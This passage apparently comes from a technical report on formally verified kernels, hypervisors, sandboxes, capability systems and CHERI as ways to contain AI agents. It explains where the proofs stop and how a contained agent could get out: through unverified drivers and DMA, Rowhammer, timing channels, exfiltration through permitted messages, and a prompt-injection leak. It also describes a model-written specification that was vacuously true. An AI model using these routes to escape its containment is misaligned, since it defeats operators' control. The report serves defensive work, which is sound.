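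| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64), hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86, without hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |

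Small differences in configuration can change which proofs apply. Another 32-bit Arm configuration, for a different board and with floating-point arithmetic switched on, has only the functional correctness proof. For RISC-V, the list of configurations omits the binary check, but the foundation's statement of what it has proved includes it.

The 64-bit Arm result is the most relevant to AI agents, which usually need a complete Linux system to work in. Hypervisor mode lets seL4 run Linux as a guest in a virtual machine, and the 64-bit Arm configuration is the only one in the table that combines this mode with the security proofs. In March 2026 Heiser expected the confidentiality proof by the middle of the year, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has finished it. The foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026)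 describes how a virtual processor's contents may remain in physical registers when the kernel switches to another thread, where they could reveal one guest's data to the next. To handle this, Proofcraft had to develop new proof techniques.

All these proofs assume a single processor core. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, repeats the project's description of seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel, with the footnote "only when running on a single core". With several cores, two system calls can change the same data at the same time. In the toy kernel, A and B could both find a frame free before either had set its bit. Heiser says seL4's verifiers are still working on the proof for a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. An operator who wants to run many agents on one large server must currently either leave most of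 its cores unused or do without the proof.

Every verified configuration also excludes direct memory access, which lets disks and network cards read and write memory without going through the processor's page tables. Many machines have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, but seL4's proofs do not model it. An agent that controlled a device might be able to make it write into another program's memory without violating the theorem. Heiser says that an IOMMU keeps a driver in its own virtual machine from compromising the rest of a system built on seL4. That may well be true, but the proofs do not establish it. Researchers at UNSW Sydney, where seL4 originated, are working on a cleaner model of the IOMMU.

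The coverage is patchy partly because the proofs take a lot of work to extend. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues took a day to add a system call that combined several existing ones, and under a person-week to update the proof. A change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### Small verified cores inside large systems

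Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. By that rule, a specification ten times as long needs a hundred times the work, so nobody is likely to verify all of Linux this way. Later projects have tried to get more from a small proof or extend proofs to several cores.

CertiKOS, from Yale, took on the multicore problem. Gu and colleagues (2016) verified a kernel of 6,500 lines of C and assembly that runs on ordinary multicore x86 machines. They split it into layers, and each layer's proof uses only the specification of the layer below. For every function, they proved a stronger kind of refinement that holds in any surroundings K, meaning anything that other threads and cores may validly be doing at the time:

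for every K, behaviours(K with the code) ⊆ behaviours(K with the specification)

This rules out the race over a free frame in the toy kernel, but it is still a functional correctness result. A separate proof of confidentiality covered a simpler, single-core version.

SeKVM applies a small proof to a very large system. KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, and it normally depends on the whole Linux kernel. Li and colleagues at Columbia University (2021) moved the code that enforces isolation into a core of fewer than 4,000 lines. They called the method microverification, and it has these steps:

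1. Give the core the processor's most privileged mode, and run the rest of KVM and Linux with fewer privileges.
2. Let only the core change the page tables that determine which memory the host and each virtual machine can reach. When Linux wants to give a page of memory to a virtual machine, it has to ask. The core checks who owns the page and takes it away from Linux before handing it over.
3. Prove that the core's code refines its specification, while treating Linux as an opponent that may make any request.
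4. Prove integrity and confidentiality for that specification.

If the proof's assumptions hold, no bug in the rest of Linux can expose or alter a virtual machine's memory. Jason Nieh, one of the researchers, called it the first proof that "a real-world multiprocessor software system" is correct and secure (Columbia Engineering, 2021). The proof does not cover availability, because Linux can always refuse to run a virtual machine. Virtual machines must encrypt whatever they send through Linux to a disk or network.

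SeKVM is proven to protect virtual machines from Linux on the host, which isn't quite the guarantee needed to contain an agent. An agent might still find a flaw in the unverified code that simulates its disk and use it to take control of the host's Linux. SeKVM's verified core would then keep the agent out of other virtual machines' memory, but would not stop it from using the host's files and network connection.

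Amazon uses a similar split in its cloud. Its Nitro Isolation Engine sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor, which still creates and schedules virtual machines but can't touch their data directly. The hypervisor must send a request to the engine for any operation that involves touching that data, and the engine checks every request. The engine is written in a restricted form of Rust. For each operation, the verifiers state what must be true beforehand and prove that the operation then always finishes with the specified result. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running sends a request to turn itself on, it must receive a particular error code, and nothing else in the system may change.

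The December 2025 announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) lists functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity as proved properties. Integrity here means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves another's private state unchanged. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference that makes an exception for information a virtual machine is permitted to reveal. Amazon also used separate verification tools to prove that the locks coordinating different cores are correct.

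Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but Amazon's later accounts are narrower. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the models and proofs at about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000. The proofs cover the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, so devices are a gap here as well as in seL4.

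The Nitro Isolation Engine is always on for customers who rent machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Amazon's general-purpose proof library is already public, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's description of what it has proved about the engine. By contrast, anyone can download and recheck seL4's proofs, which have been open source since 2014.

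### Sandboxes inside one process

Software fault isolation confines code without giving it a separate process or virtual machine. Wahbe and colleagues introduced it in 1993. The method adds instructions to a program so that every memory access stays inside one region. Suppose the region starts at address b and is 2^32 bytes long. If the program asks for position x, the added instructions use this address instead:

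a = b + (x mod 2^32)

The remainder is between 0 and 2^32 − 1 for any x, so the address a always lies in the region. An access of several bytes could still run past the end of the region, so sandboxes usually leave unusable memory next to it. The program's jumps need similar limits so that it can't skip the added instructions.

A checker can confirm all this in the finished machine code before it runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. Morrisett and colleagues (2012) built such a checker, RockSalt, for Native Client, Google's system for running such code in a browser. They proved in Coq, another proof assistant, that any program RockSalt accepts obeys the sandbox's rules on a formal model of the x86 processor. RockSalt consists of fewer than 100 lines of C and some generated tables, so verifying it is a much smaller job than verifying a kernel.

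WebAssembly, a portable code format that browsers and some cloud services run, uses the same idea. A program refers to positions in its own block of memory, and it can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. Its isolation normally depends on the compiler adding every necessary check. Johnson and colleagues (2021) built VeriWasm to look for those checks in the compiled x86 code, and proved its method sound. Bosamiya and colleagues (2022) instead verified their own compiler, vWasm, proving that the code it produces stays inside its sandbox for every WebAssembly program it compiles.

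These proofs rule out reads and writes outside the memory region, and jumps that would bypass the added checks. They don't cover what the host's functions do when the program calls them. If one of those functions opens any file the program requests, an agent can read the host's files without accessing memory outside the region.

### The verified systems compared

| System | Property proved | Level reached | Deployment |
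|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Functional correctness; integrity and confidentiality in some configurations | C code, and the compiled binary in some configurations; one core | Electric cars, aircraft communications, defence systems |
| CertiKOS | Functional correctness with several cores | C and assembly | Research |
| SeKVM | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | C and assembly of the core; several cores | Research |
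| Nitro Isolation Engine | Functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the operations covered so far | Rust source code | Amazon's Graviton5 cloud machines |
| RockSalt | Accepted programs obey the sandbox's rules | x86 machine code, on a formal model | Research |
| VeriWasm | Accepted programs keep to their own memory | x86 machine code | Fastly, a cloud company |
| vWasm | Compiled programs stay inside the sandbox | x86 machine code, on a formal model | Research |

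## Capability systems and proofs about what an agent may reach

A verified kernel enforces whatever access the system's builder has granted, including access the builder should have withheld. Mainstream operating systems make it easy to grant too much. A program on an ordinary Linux machine can normally open every file that the person who started it can open, so an AI agent running under a developer's account starts with access to the developer's keys, email and source code. In a capability system, a program starts with only the access tokens that somebody gives it. For some of these systems, researchers have proved that a program's authority (what it can reach and do) can't grow beyond what those tokens allow.

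### Access lists and capabilities

Lampson, who posed the confinement problem, also described the access matrix, a table of who may do what. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use this small example:

| | Password file | A user's file | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Read | Write | Nothing |
| Bob | Read | Nothing | Read |
| Carol | Read | Write | Read |

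An access control list stores one column of this table with each file, while a capability system stores one row with each user or program. The information looks the same either way, but Miller and colleagues reject the common view that the two systems are equivalent. They argue that the table is only a snapshot, which leaves out how a program refers to a file and how the entries may change.

When access depends on a list, a program gives the system a file name, and the system checks whether the account running the program may open that file. Any program on the account can therefore use any of the account's permissions by giving the right name, which security researchers call ambient authority. A capability is both a name and a permission, so a program can't refer to a resource that it has no right to use.

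Access lists also have to name whoever they admit. Nobody could keep them up to date for programs that start and stop all day, so in practice they name accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that gave each running program its own rights, whereas every capability system did. Ten agents running under one account would therefore have the same rights in an access-list system, but each could hold a different set of capabilities in a capability system.

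### The confused deputy

The standard example of ambient authority going wrong comes from Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*. It happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. To allow this, the company gave the compiler permission to write any file in that directory.
2. The same directory held the customers' billing records.
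3. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The compiler had permission, so the system agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to specify which one to use when it opened a file. Hardy notes that it couldn't solve this by refusing to write to any file in the system directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Checking for the billing file's name would protect only that file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

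With capabilities, the company would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user would supply a token for the debugging output. The compiler would use the first token to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains that Unix programs can get a similar effect if a launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

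An agent that reads a stranger's document while holding its user's permissions has much the same problem as Hardy's compiler. In the Claude Cowork leak, the attacker supplied the instructions and the user's permissions let the agent carry them out. Capabilities solve only part of this problem. The compiler was ordinary code that would reliably match each token to its purpose, but text in a document can cause a language model to use the wrong one. If an agent holds one token for private files and another for outgoing messages, the tokens don't stop it from copying the files into a message. The operator has to withhold one of them while the agent reads untrusted text.

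### Why authority cannot spread

Miller and colleagues point out that a program can pass a capability to another program only if it has a capability for the recipient. They are answering critics who have long objected that programs can pass their capabilities on, so nobody can keep authority from spreading. Suppose Alice, a program, wants to give another program, Bob, access to a third, Carol. Messages travel only along capabilities, so Alice needs a capability for Bob as well as one for Carol. If no chain of capabilities leads from Alice to Bob, Alice can't give Bob anything.

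Confinement then depends on how programs are connected, and the proof is short. If no capability leads into or out of a group of programs, members can send capabilities only to other members. Any program that a member creates joins the group and gets its capabilities from its creator. So after one step there is still no capability that crosses the group's boundary, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof assumes nothing about what the programs compute or how clever they are.

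Not every system of access rights allows such an argument. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that, under sufficiently general rules for changing rights, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program could ever acquire a particular right. Lipton and Snyder's take-grant model of 1977 restricts the rules enough for an algorithm to answer quickly. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, adapted this model to seL4 and checked the result by machine. Let auth(S, x) be the combined rights that subsystem S holds over an existing object x. Then for any upper limit c:

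auth(S, x) ≤ c now ⇒ auth(S, x) ≤ c after every sequence of commands

The theorem's guarantee depends on what counts as one subsystem. In the paper's example, a resource manager sets up two subsystems and can at first pass capabilities to both. While it can do so, all three count as a single subsystem, so the theorem doesn't keep the two apart. They become separate only when the manager deletes its own capabilities for them and exits. A program that coordinates several agents and can pass capabilities to each of them would join them in the same way, and their separation would then depend on how that program behaves.

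The theorem is also limited to rights and does not cover the flow of information. If A may write to B and B may write to C, then A's data can reach C through B even though A has no right to C. Elkaduwe and colleagues also exclude covert channels, and they doubt that anyone can close all the timing channels on standard hardware.

Critics have also objected that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues reply with an example in which Alice gives Bob a capability for a forwarder, which passes messages on to Carol, and keeps a separate capability that switches the forwarder off. If Bob shares his access with others, their messages also go through the forwarder, so Alice can cut everyone off at once. An operator could end an agent's access to a database the same way once the agent finishes its task.

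### KeyKOS and EROS

KeyKOS, the operating system that Hardy and colleagues built on these ideas, confined programs with "factories", which created new copies of a protected program. In 1988 Karger wrote that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, but eight pages later he acknowledged that KeyKOS had solved it. KeyKOS limited authority by design, and its successor EROS added a proof.

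EROS has a "constructor" for each program, which does the factory's job. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, outlines how it works:

1. The developer gives the constructor the program and the capabilities that every new copy will start with.
2. The constructor tests those initial capabilities for any that would let a copy send data out. A capability for another constructor passes the test if that constructor's programs are themselves confined.
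3. A customer can ask for the result before starting a copy.
4. A new copy can write only to the customer who started it. Any further permission has to come from that customer.

This is close to Lampson's case of a customer who wants to use someone else's program without letting the program report to its owner. The test must account for the fact that a read-only folder may contain a capability that allows writing. EROS therefore has "weak" capabilities. Any capability a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only and weak, however many folders the program goes through.

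Shapiro and Weber's proof of the confinement mechanism, published in 2000, covers its design but not all of the code that implements it. In slides from 2004, Shapiro wrote that the mechanism was verified but that the implementation "is not (and won't be)". Shapiro (2005) added in a mailing-list reply, *Re: confinement with endogenous verification*, that a "fairly serious" effort at model checking, which automatically explores a program's possible states, had found that the real code satisfied the formal model. Shapiro wrote that bugs were still possible. EROS thus offered a proof guarantee for its rules but something closer to a search-cost guarantee for its code. seL4 later closed much of this gap, because *seL4 enforces integrity* proves that its limit on the spread of authority holds for the C code.

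According to the same message, the EROS shell, the program from which users start other programs, ran the check all the time. Most other programs did not, partly because the shell's check covers everything inside the program it starts. Nearly all EROS programs were confined, and Shapiro thought the main benefit was that developers had to design them that way.

### Capsicum, and what Linux calls capabilities

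Capsicum brought capabilities to an existing Unix system. Its developers presented it in 2010, and FreeBSD has included it since version 9.0. When a process enters capability mode, it loses the permissions of the account that started it. It keeps only the files and connections it already has open, though other processes can pass it more. Each open file also has flags that limit what the process may do with it, for example by letting it read but not write.

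This works because Unix programs already refer to an open file by a small number, called a file descriptor, that the kernel looks up in the process's own table. A process can't get access to a new file by guessing a number. A contained decompression program could receive one file open for reading and another for writing, and would have no way to open a third.

Capsicum's limit is designed but not proved, because the FreeBSD kernel enforces it and nobody has verified that kernel. Capability mode reduces the attack surface, but an agent that found a suitable flaw in the remaining system calls could still take over the kernel and ignore the limit.

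Linux uses the word "capabilities" for the separate privileges that make up the administrator's powers, such as permission to configure the network or override file permissions. These privileges don't refer to particular resources. A process that may override file permissions can do so for every file it can name, so the privileges are a form of ambient authority. Removing them from a container is sensible, but it doesn't provide the kind of confinement that EROS does.

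### CHERI

CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is a number giving the address of some data, so a program can produce a new one by arithmetic. A CHERI pointer, or capability, also carries the bounds of the memory it may access, a set of permissions and a one-bit tag that shows it is genuine. The processor checks all three at every access. Instructions can narrow the bounds or remove permissions, but cannot widen or add to them. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working.

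*Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a secret key is stored directly after a number called x. A faulty program takes a pointer to x, moves it forward one place and prints what it finds there. On an ordinary processor, this typically prints the key. On CHERI, the pointer's address moves but its bounds still cover only x, so the processor stops the program. Mistakes like this matter a great deal for sandboxes written in C. Microsoft estimates that memory-safety problems caused 70% of the vulnerabilities it patched between 2006 and 2018.

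A definition in *SCHERI* (2026) makes the comparison between capabilities exact. Leaving out a label that has to stay the same, let p be a capability's permissions and let its range run from address b up to e. One capability is no stronger than another when:

(p′, b′, e′) ⊑ (p, b, e), meaning p′ ⊑ p and [b′, e′) ⊆ [b, e)

The main theorem about CHERI is that, whatever code runs, the set of capabilities a program can reach never grows until control passes to another security domain, for example when the program calls the operating system. This set includes capabilities the program could load from memory. Nienhuis and colleagues proved the theorem in Isabelle for CHERI-MIPS, an early version whose full instruction set takes about 7,000 lines to specify. They also proved that code without permission to write a region of memory leaves that region unchanged.

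Arm then built Morello, a prototype processor based on one of its commercial designs. Morello's specification is far larger, at 62,000 lines, or 210,000 after translation into Isabelle. According to a 2022 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, the team divided the problem by proving two facts about every instruction. Any capability the instruction writes to a register must be derived through permitted operations from capabilities it received, apart from the defined ways of changing domain. Any memory access it makes must be authorized by a capability with suitable bounds and permissions. The theorem about the whole machine follows from these facts.

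The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. It exposed three errors in the specification that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm corrected them before manufacturing the chip. Every chip built to the uncorrected specification would have had the same flaws, probably with no way to repair them after sale.

CHERI's limit on authority is therefore proved for the instruction set. The Morello proof doesn't show that the physical chip follows its specification, and it excludes timing and interactions between cores. It also assumes that the software managing address translation is trustworthy. An agent on a Morello machine couldn't forge a capability by running unusual instructions, but it might still get one from a badly written kernel.

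Researchers have since worked on several of these gaps. *VeriCHERI* (2024) applies formal verification to a chip's hardware description. It checks a weaker property, which allows a single capability to grow as long as the program's capabilities together gain no new access. For example, a program that already holds capabilities for addresses 0–99 and 100–199 could combine them into one for 0–199. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) verifies the design of one small processor. *SCHERI* presents proofs about speculation, the processor feature behind Spectre, for code that follows the "constant-time" rules against revealing secrets through timing. *Griotte* (2026), a paper on verified compartments in software, cites a 2025 proof by Hammond and colleagues that Morello supports strong encapsulation, which lets code keep its private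 data away from untrusted code it works with.

### Capabilities for an agent's actions

Kernels and processors control access to memory and files, but an agent can do a lot of harm through actions such as transferring money or deleting a database. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system that gives agents capability tokens for the actions they may take. One component interprets each agent's intent, applies the policy and manages the tokens. The proposal lists formal verification of the policy engine and token manager as a way to harden the system, so this limit on authority is still only a design.

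Moon and Varshney prove a limit at this level with a method they call containment verification. They apply it to the agent's framework, the software that turns a model's output into real effects. The model's output first becomes a typed action, a choice from a fixed list with any details filled in, such as "read the file with this name". The framework then carries out or rejects the action. The proof represents each response as a boundary event, and a rejection is an event with no effect.

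The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the AI as a method that has no code and returns an action. The verifier has no information about this method except the type of its result, so it must prove that the policy holds for every possible action. Specialists call this "havoc" semantics.

The soundness theorem connects a simple model M with a more detailed model I of how the framework operates. Let Π(s, a, e, s′) mean that the policy allows the framework, in state s, to respond to action a with event e and move to state s′. The theorem has two premises:

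1. Every run of M obeys its policy. For every sequence of actions and every step i, Π_M(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) holds.
2. I refines M, in the same way that seL4's C code refines its specification, except that matching steps must also have the same action and corresponding events. If M's step obeys M's policy, I's step obeys I's policy.

Every run of I therefore obeys its policy, whichever AI chooses the actions. By the second premise, M has a run that matches I's run step by step when given the same actions. M's run obeys the policy by the first premise, and the second premise implies that I's run does too.

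Applying I to the real world requires a further assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Every external effect available to the agent must pass through the typed interface and appear in the model as a boundary event. Dafny can't check this, because it depends on how the operator has installed the framework and on everything the framework runs on.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent's work as a graph of steps. They gave it an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in a chosen workspace, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Suppose the workspace is a folder called "project", the only approved tool is a calculator, and the limit is 50 steps. A request to read a file in "project" succeeds. Requests to read a file in another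 folder, send an email or take a 51st step produce events with no effect.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs through an automated pipeline. Moon and Varshney ran it four times on two small workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through a workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

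This is far less work than the 20 person-years that seL4's original proof took, but PocketFlow is also a tiny target with a simple policy. Moon and Varshney have not yet applied the method to a large framework such as LangChain, where an interface might have dozens of actions.

A model that writes both a specification and its proof could make the specification too easy to satisfy. The pipeline tries to prevent this by hiding the framework's code from the model while it writes the safety property. The pipeline then automatically checks that the specification is valid Dafny, that the proof fails when its essential content is removed, and that the proof also fails when a plausible mistake is inserted.

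One specification passed all three checks but did not restrict which documents the agent could read. The agent in the document workflow was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template for the safety property had fields only for files and tools. When Moon and Varshney let the model see the framework's code for comparison, it detected the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The property required every tool call on the list to be approved, so it was true because the list never contained anything. Without access to the code, the model had treated each document as a tool call, which gave the property something to restrict. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each list in a safety property can contain something.

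### The trade-off between a narrow interface and a useful agent

How much containment verification guarantees depends on which actions the interface offers. "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it," Moon and Varshney write. These invented examples show how the guarantee weakens as the actions become more general:

| Action offered | What a proof can rule out | What the agent can still do |
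|---|---|---|
| Send one of four fixed messages | Any other message | Signal through its choice of message |
| Read a file in the workspace | Requests for files elsewhere | Read any secret left in the workspace |
| Send text to one approved address | Messages to other addresses | Send that address anything it has read |
| Run any shell command | Running more commands than the limit | Anything the sandbox underneath allows |

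An agent that sends 100 messages, each chosen from four options, can convey at most 100 × log₂ 4 = 200 bits, not counting any information in their timing. That is too little for a 256-bit cryptographic key. A single free-text message of 1,000 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, can carry about 6,600 bits, enough for 25 such keys.

A shell is the hardest case, and coding agents normally use one. These agents have to compile programs, run tests and use tools that nobody listed in advance. The interface can represent all of this as one action, "run this command", but the command's text can contain an entire program. A proof that every command went through the interface would be correct but would establish almost nothing about what the commands did. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", so the sandbox,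 kernel and hardware have to contain the agent.

One way to keep both the shell and a useful proof is to move the narrow interface to the boundary of a virtual machine. The agent could have an unrestricted shell inside the machine, with no network connection, and anything leaving the machine would have to go through a short list of verified actions. The shell's effects would then stay inside, provided the virtual machine's isolation holds. A verified hypervisor could supply much of the evidence for effect exclusivity, which containment verification has to assume. However, the agent couldn't freely download software or consult websites, and each new way to reach the outside would need its own action and proof.

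Narrow interfaces still permit harmful actions. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers can still pay one for goods that never arrived. A policy can refer to earlier events, so it could forbid all outgoing messages once the agent has read a private file, or cap the agent's total spending in a day. But it can't determine whether an invoice is honest or a message is misleading. Moon and Varshney exclude such properties because these properties depend on what the content means.

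Another difficulty is that PocketFlow's policy compares a file's name with the workspace's name, but the operating system decides which file that name leads to. The policy therefore separates naming a file from having permission to use it, the same separation that caused Hardy's problem. If the framework could access files only through a capability for the workspace folder, the limit would apply to the files themselves.

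### Whether a better model weakens the guarantee

Moon and Varshney name three ways in which a deployed guarantee can fail:

- The refinement proof may not go through. Dafny then refuses to accept it, so the operator finds out before using the framework.
- An effect may bypass the interface, for example through a flaw in Python, the kernel or the hardware, or through a direct network connection that the operator overlooked.
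- The policy may not express what the operator wanted, as with the empty list of tool calls.

They argue that none of these grows with the model's ability. The guarantee depends on whether the specification matches the running system, which they call "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability". By contrast, they say, the success of safety training depends on how a particular model behaves and is hard to verify for its successor.

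The argument is right that a more able model doesn't create gaps, such as a missing rule in the policy or a second route to the network, but such a model is more likely to find them. As long as the proof matches the running code, no model can commit a violation through the verified interface. The only protection against routes around the interface is that they are hard to find. The same is true of harmful combinations of permitted actions, which a weaker agent might never think of.

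Moon and Varshney's ranking of safety methods also places sandboxes below containment verification, on the grounds that only testing and review support them. That is fair for the widely used sandboxes they name, such as Docker and Firecracker, but not for a verified kernel such as seL4, whose proofs cover every program just as havoc semantics covers every action. Containment verification has one clear advantage over retraining a model, which is that when an operator closes a gap in the framework or its policy, the repair applies to every later model that uses the same interface.

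## What the proofs assume, and the faults found outside them

An agent that can't break a theorem can still look for a false assumption behind it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of the best-known verified kernel. They concern a small amount of unproved code, the hardware, devices that access memory directly, side channels, and the logic and software used for the proof. The project regards the list as a strength, because anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. An operator also depends on having the right specification and setting up the system correctly, and no kernel proof can settle either.

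### Code the proof leaves out

seL4 contains about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on Arm processors, which mainly handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. Every system call passes through some of this code. A mistake in it could return control to a program while the processor was still in kernel mode, and the isolation theorems would then be worthless even though the C code was correct. People have reviewed these lines thoroughly. CertiKOS's developers verified their kernel's assembly along with its C, so the gap is not a limit of the method, but seL4's proof still has it.

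The assembly also manages the processor's caches and its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which keeps recent page-table lookups so the processor needn't repeat them. Suppose the toy kernel from earlier takes a frame from process A and gives it to B. If the kernel doesn't clear the old entry from the TLB, A can still use that frame, even though the kernel's page tables no longer allow it. The proof assumes that the assembly handles this correctly.

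Another 1,200 lines start the kernel. The proof shows that each step preserves the invariants, but it assumes that the boot code produces a first state in which they hold. If the toy kernel started with one frame in both processes' tables, the proof would not show that later steps remove the overlap. The verifiers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, down to the executable specification. The boot code finishes before any contained program runs, so an agent has little chance to influence it but could benefit from an existing mistake.

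A subtler assumption concerns the kernel's own use of memory. The page tables that the kernel controls also affect how it reads and writes its own data. The verifiers proved a set of conditions under which this causes no trouble, but they did not check by machine that the set was complete, so, according to seL4's list, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

### Hardware and devices

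The proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts, but contained software can sometimes make this assumption false. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts, which may belong to another program or to the kernel. A changed bit in a page table could give a program access that the kernel never granted, breaking both integrity and confidentiality. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if software or a physical attacker can make the hardware misbehave.

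This assumption now depends less on the verifiers' own reading of a manual, because the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets have formal specifications and the check on seL4's compiled code is linked to them. But a formal specification doesn't guarantee that a particular chip follows it. Researchers have proved that the design of a small processor, CHERIoT-Ibex, follows its specification, though a proof about a processor's logic would not rule out Rowhammer, which is a physical effect in the memory chips.

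seL4's proofs also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, since a network card with a faulty driver could overwrite the kernel and undo every theorem. In Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an archived version of the list, the UNSW Sydney group behind seL4 reported that it was working to remove this assumption with an Arm unit that restricts devices' access to memory. The assumption is still on the current list, which requires formal verification of the drivers for such devices if the proof is to carry over.

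Smaller drivers would make that more practical. Heiser describes a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Linux's driver for the same hardware has 4,775 lines. Initial explorations suggest that automatic tools can verify components of this size, and Heiser expects LionsOS to be fully verified in 2027.

Joanna Rutkowska, then developing the security-focused operating system Qubes, made a broader objection on the blog The Invisible Things (2010). Rutkowska argued that software alone can attack a verified kernel through the hardware beneath it. The assumption "we trust the hardware" therefore excludes more than attackers who can touch the machine, though readers may not realise this. The chipset, which connects the processor to memory and devices, had hundreds of configuration registers, and as far as Rutkowska knew, no kernel proof modelled them. These registers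 control at least two features that a secure kernel depends on. One is the IOMMU, which restricts devices' access to memory and without which Rutkowska saw no security benefit in a microkernel. The other is trusted boot, which is meant to verify that the machine started with unaltered software.

Rutkowska's team had already exploited a flaw in Intel's trusted boot technology. Rutkowska wrote that such a flaw, combined with other researchers' work on network cards, could let a remote attacker take over a machine even if its kernel was verified. Verification might never catch up with hardware, because manufacturers would release several new generations while researchers were still modelling the old one.

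The objection is right about the scope of the proofs, and sixteen years later seL4's proofs still don't model an IOMMU. The prediction looks too pessimistic about instruction sets, which now have formal models. How much the rest matters for containment depends on the hardware an agent can influence. An agent in a virtual machine with no network device has fewer ways to reach the chipset than one that controls a real network card.

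### Configuration, specification and the proof checker

A correct kernel gives little protection if the operator builds it with the wrong settings or gives an agent the wrong capabilities. Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity also depends on the set-up. Mistakes are likely, since Heiser says designing a good system on seL4 takes deep expertise that few people have. LionsOS reduces the risk by fixing the modules and their permitted connections when the system is built, so designers don't have to handle capabilities directly.

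The specification is harder to check, because a proof shows "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", according to the archived page. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, since those expectations are informal. The proofs of integrity and confidentiality reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. IronFleet's code made sure that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that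 they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the property. In Chapar, a check in an example program could never fail because the condition it tested was always true at that point.

A faulty proof checker could accept a false theorem, which would leave the guarantee unproven even if the kernel happened to be correct. Isabelle/HOL, which checks most of seL4's proofs, keeps the code that must be correct as small as possible, and a separate small program can recheck the result. The comparison of the C code with the compiled kernel also uses two automatic solvers, which provide less assurance. The proofs assume that the axioms of higher-order logic don't contradict each other, and a contradiction would also affect much of mathematics.

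Fonseca and colleagues found three faults in verification tools. In the most serious one, a tool that managed IronFleet's verification reported success when the prover had crashed, so it would accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The critical faults were all in the scripts and error handling around the core code that reasons about proofs, not in the core code itself. An operator can test those surrounding parts by giving the tools a program that ought to fail.

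### Why a confidentiality proof can miss a leak

In the model behind seL4's confidentiality theorem, an observer in state s has a view V(s), made up of the registers and memory it can read. A program on a real machine can also measure time, so it observes

(V(s), T(s, h))

where T is how long its instructions take and h is hidden state inside the processor, such as the contents of a cache. The theorem establishes that V doesn't depend on the secret. T can still depend on the secret through h, and the theorem remains true.

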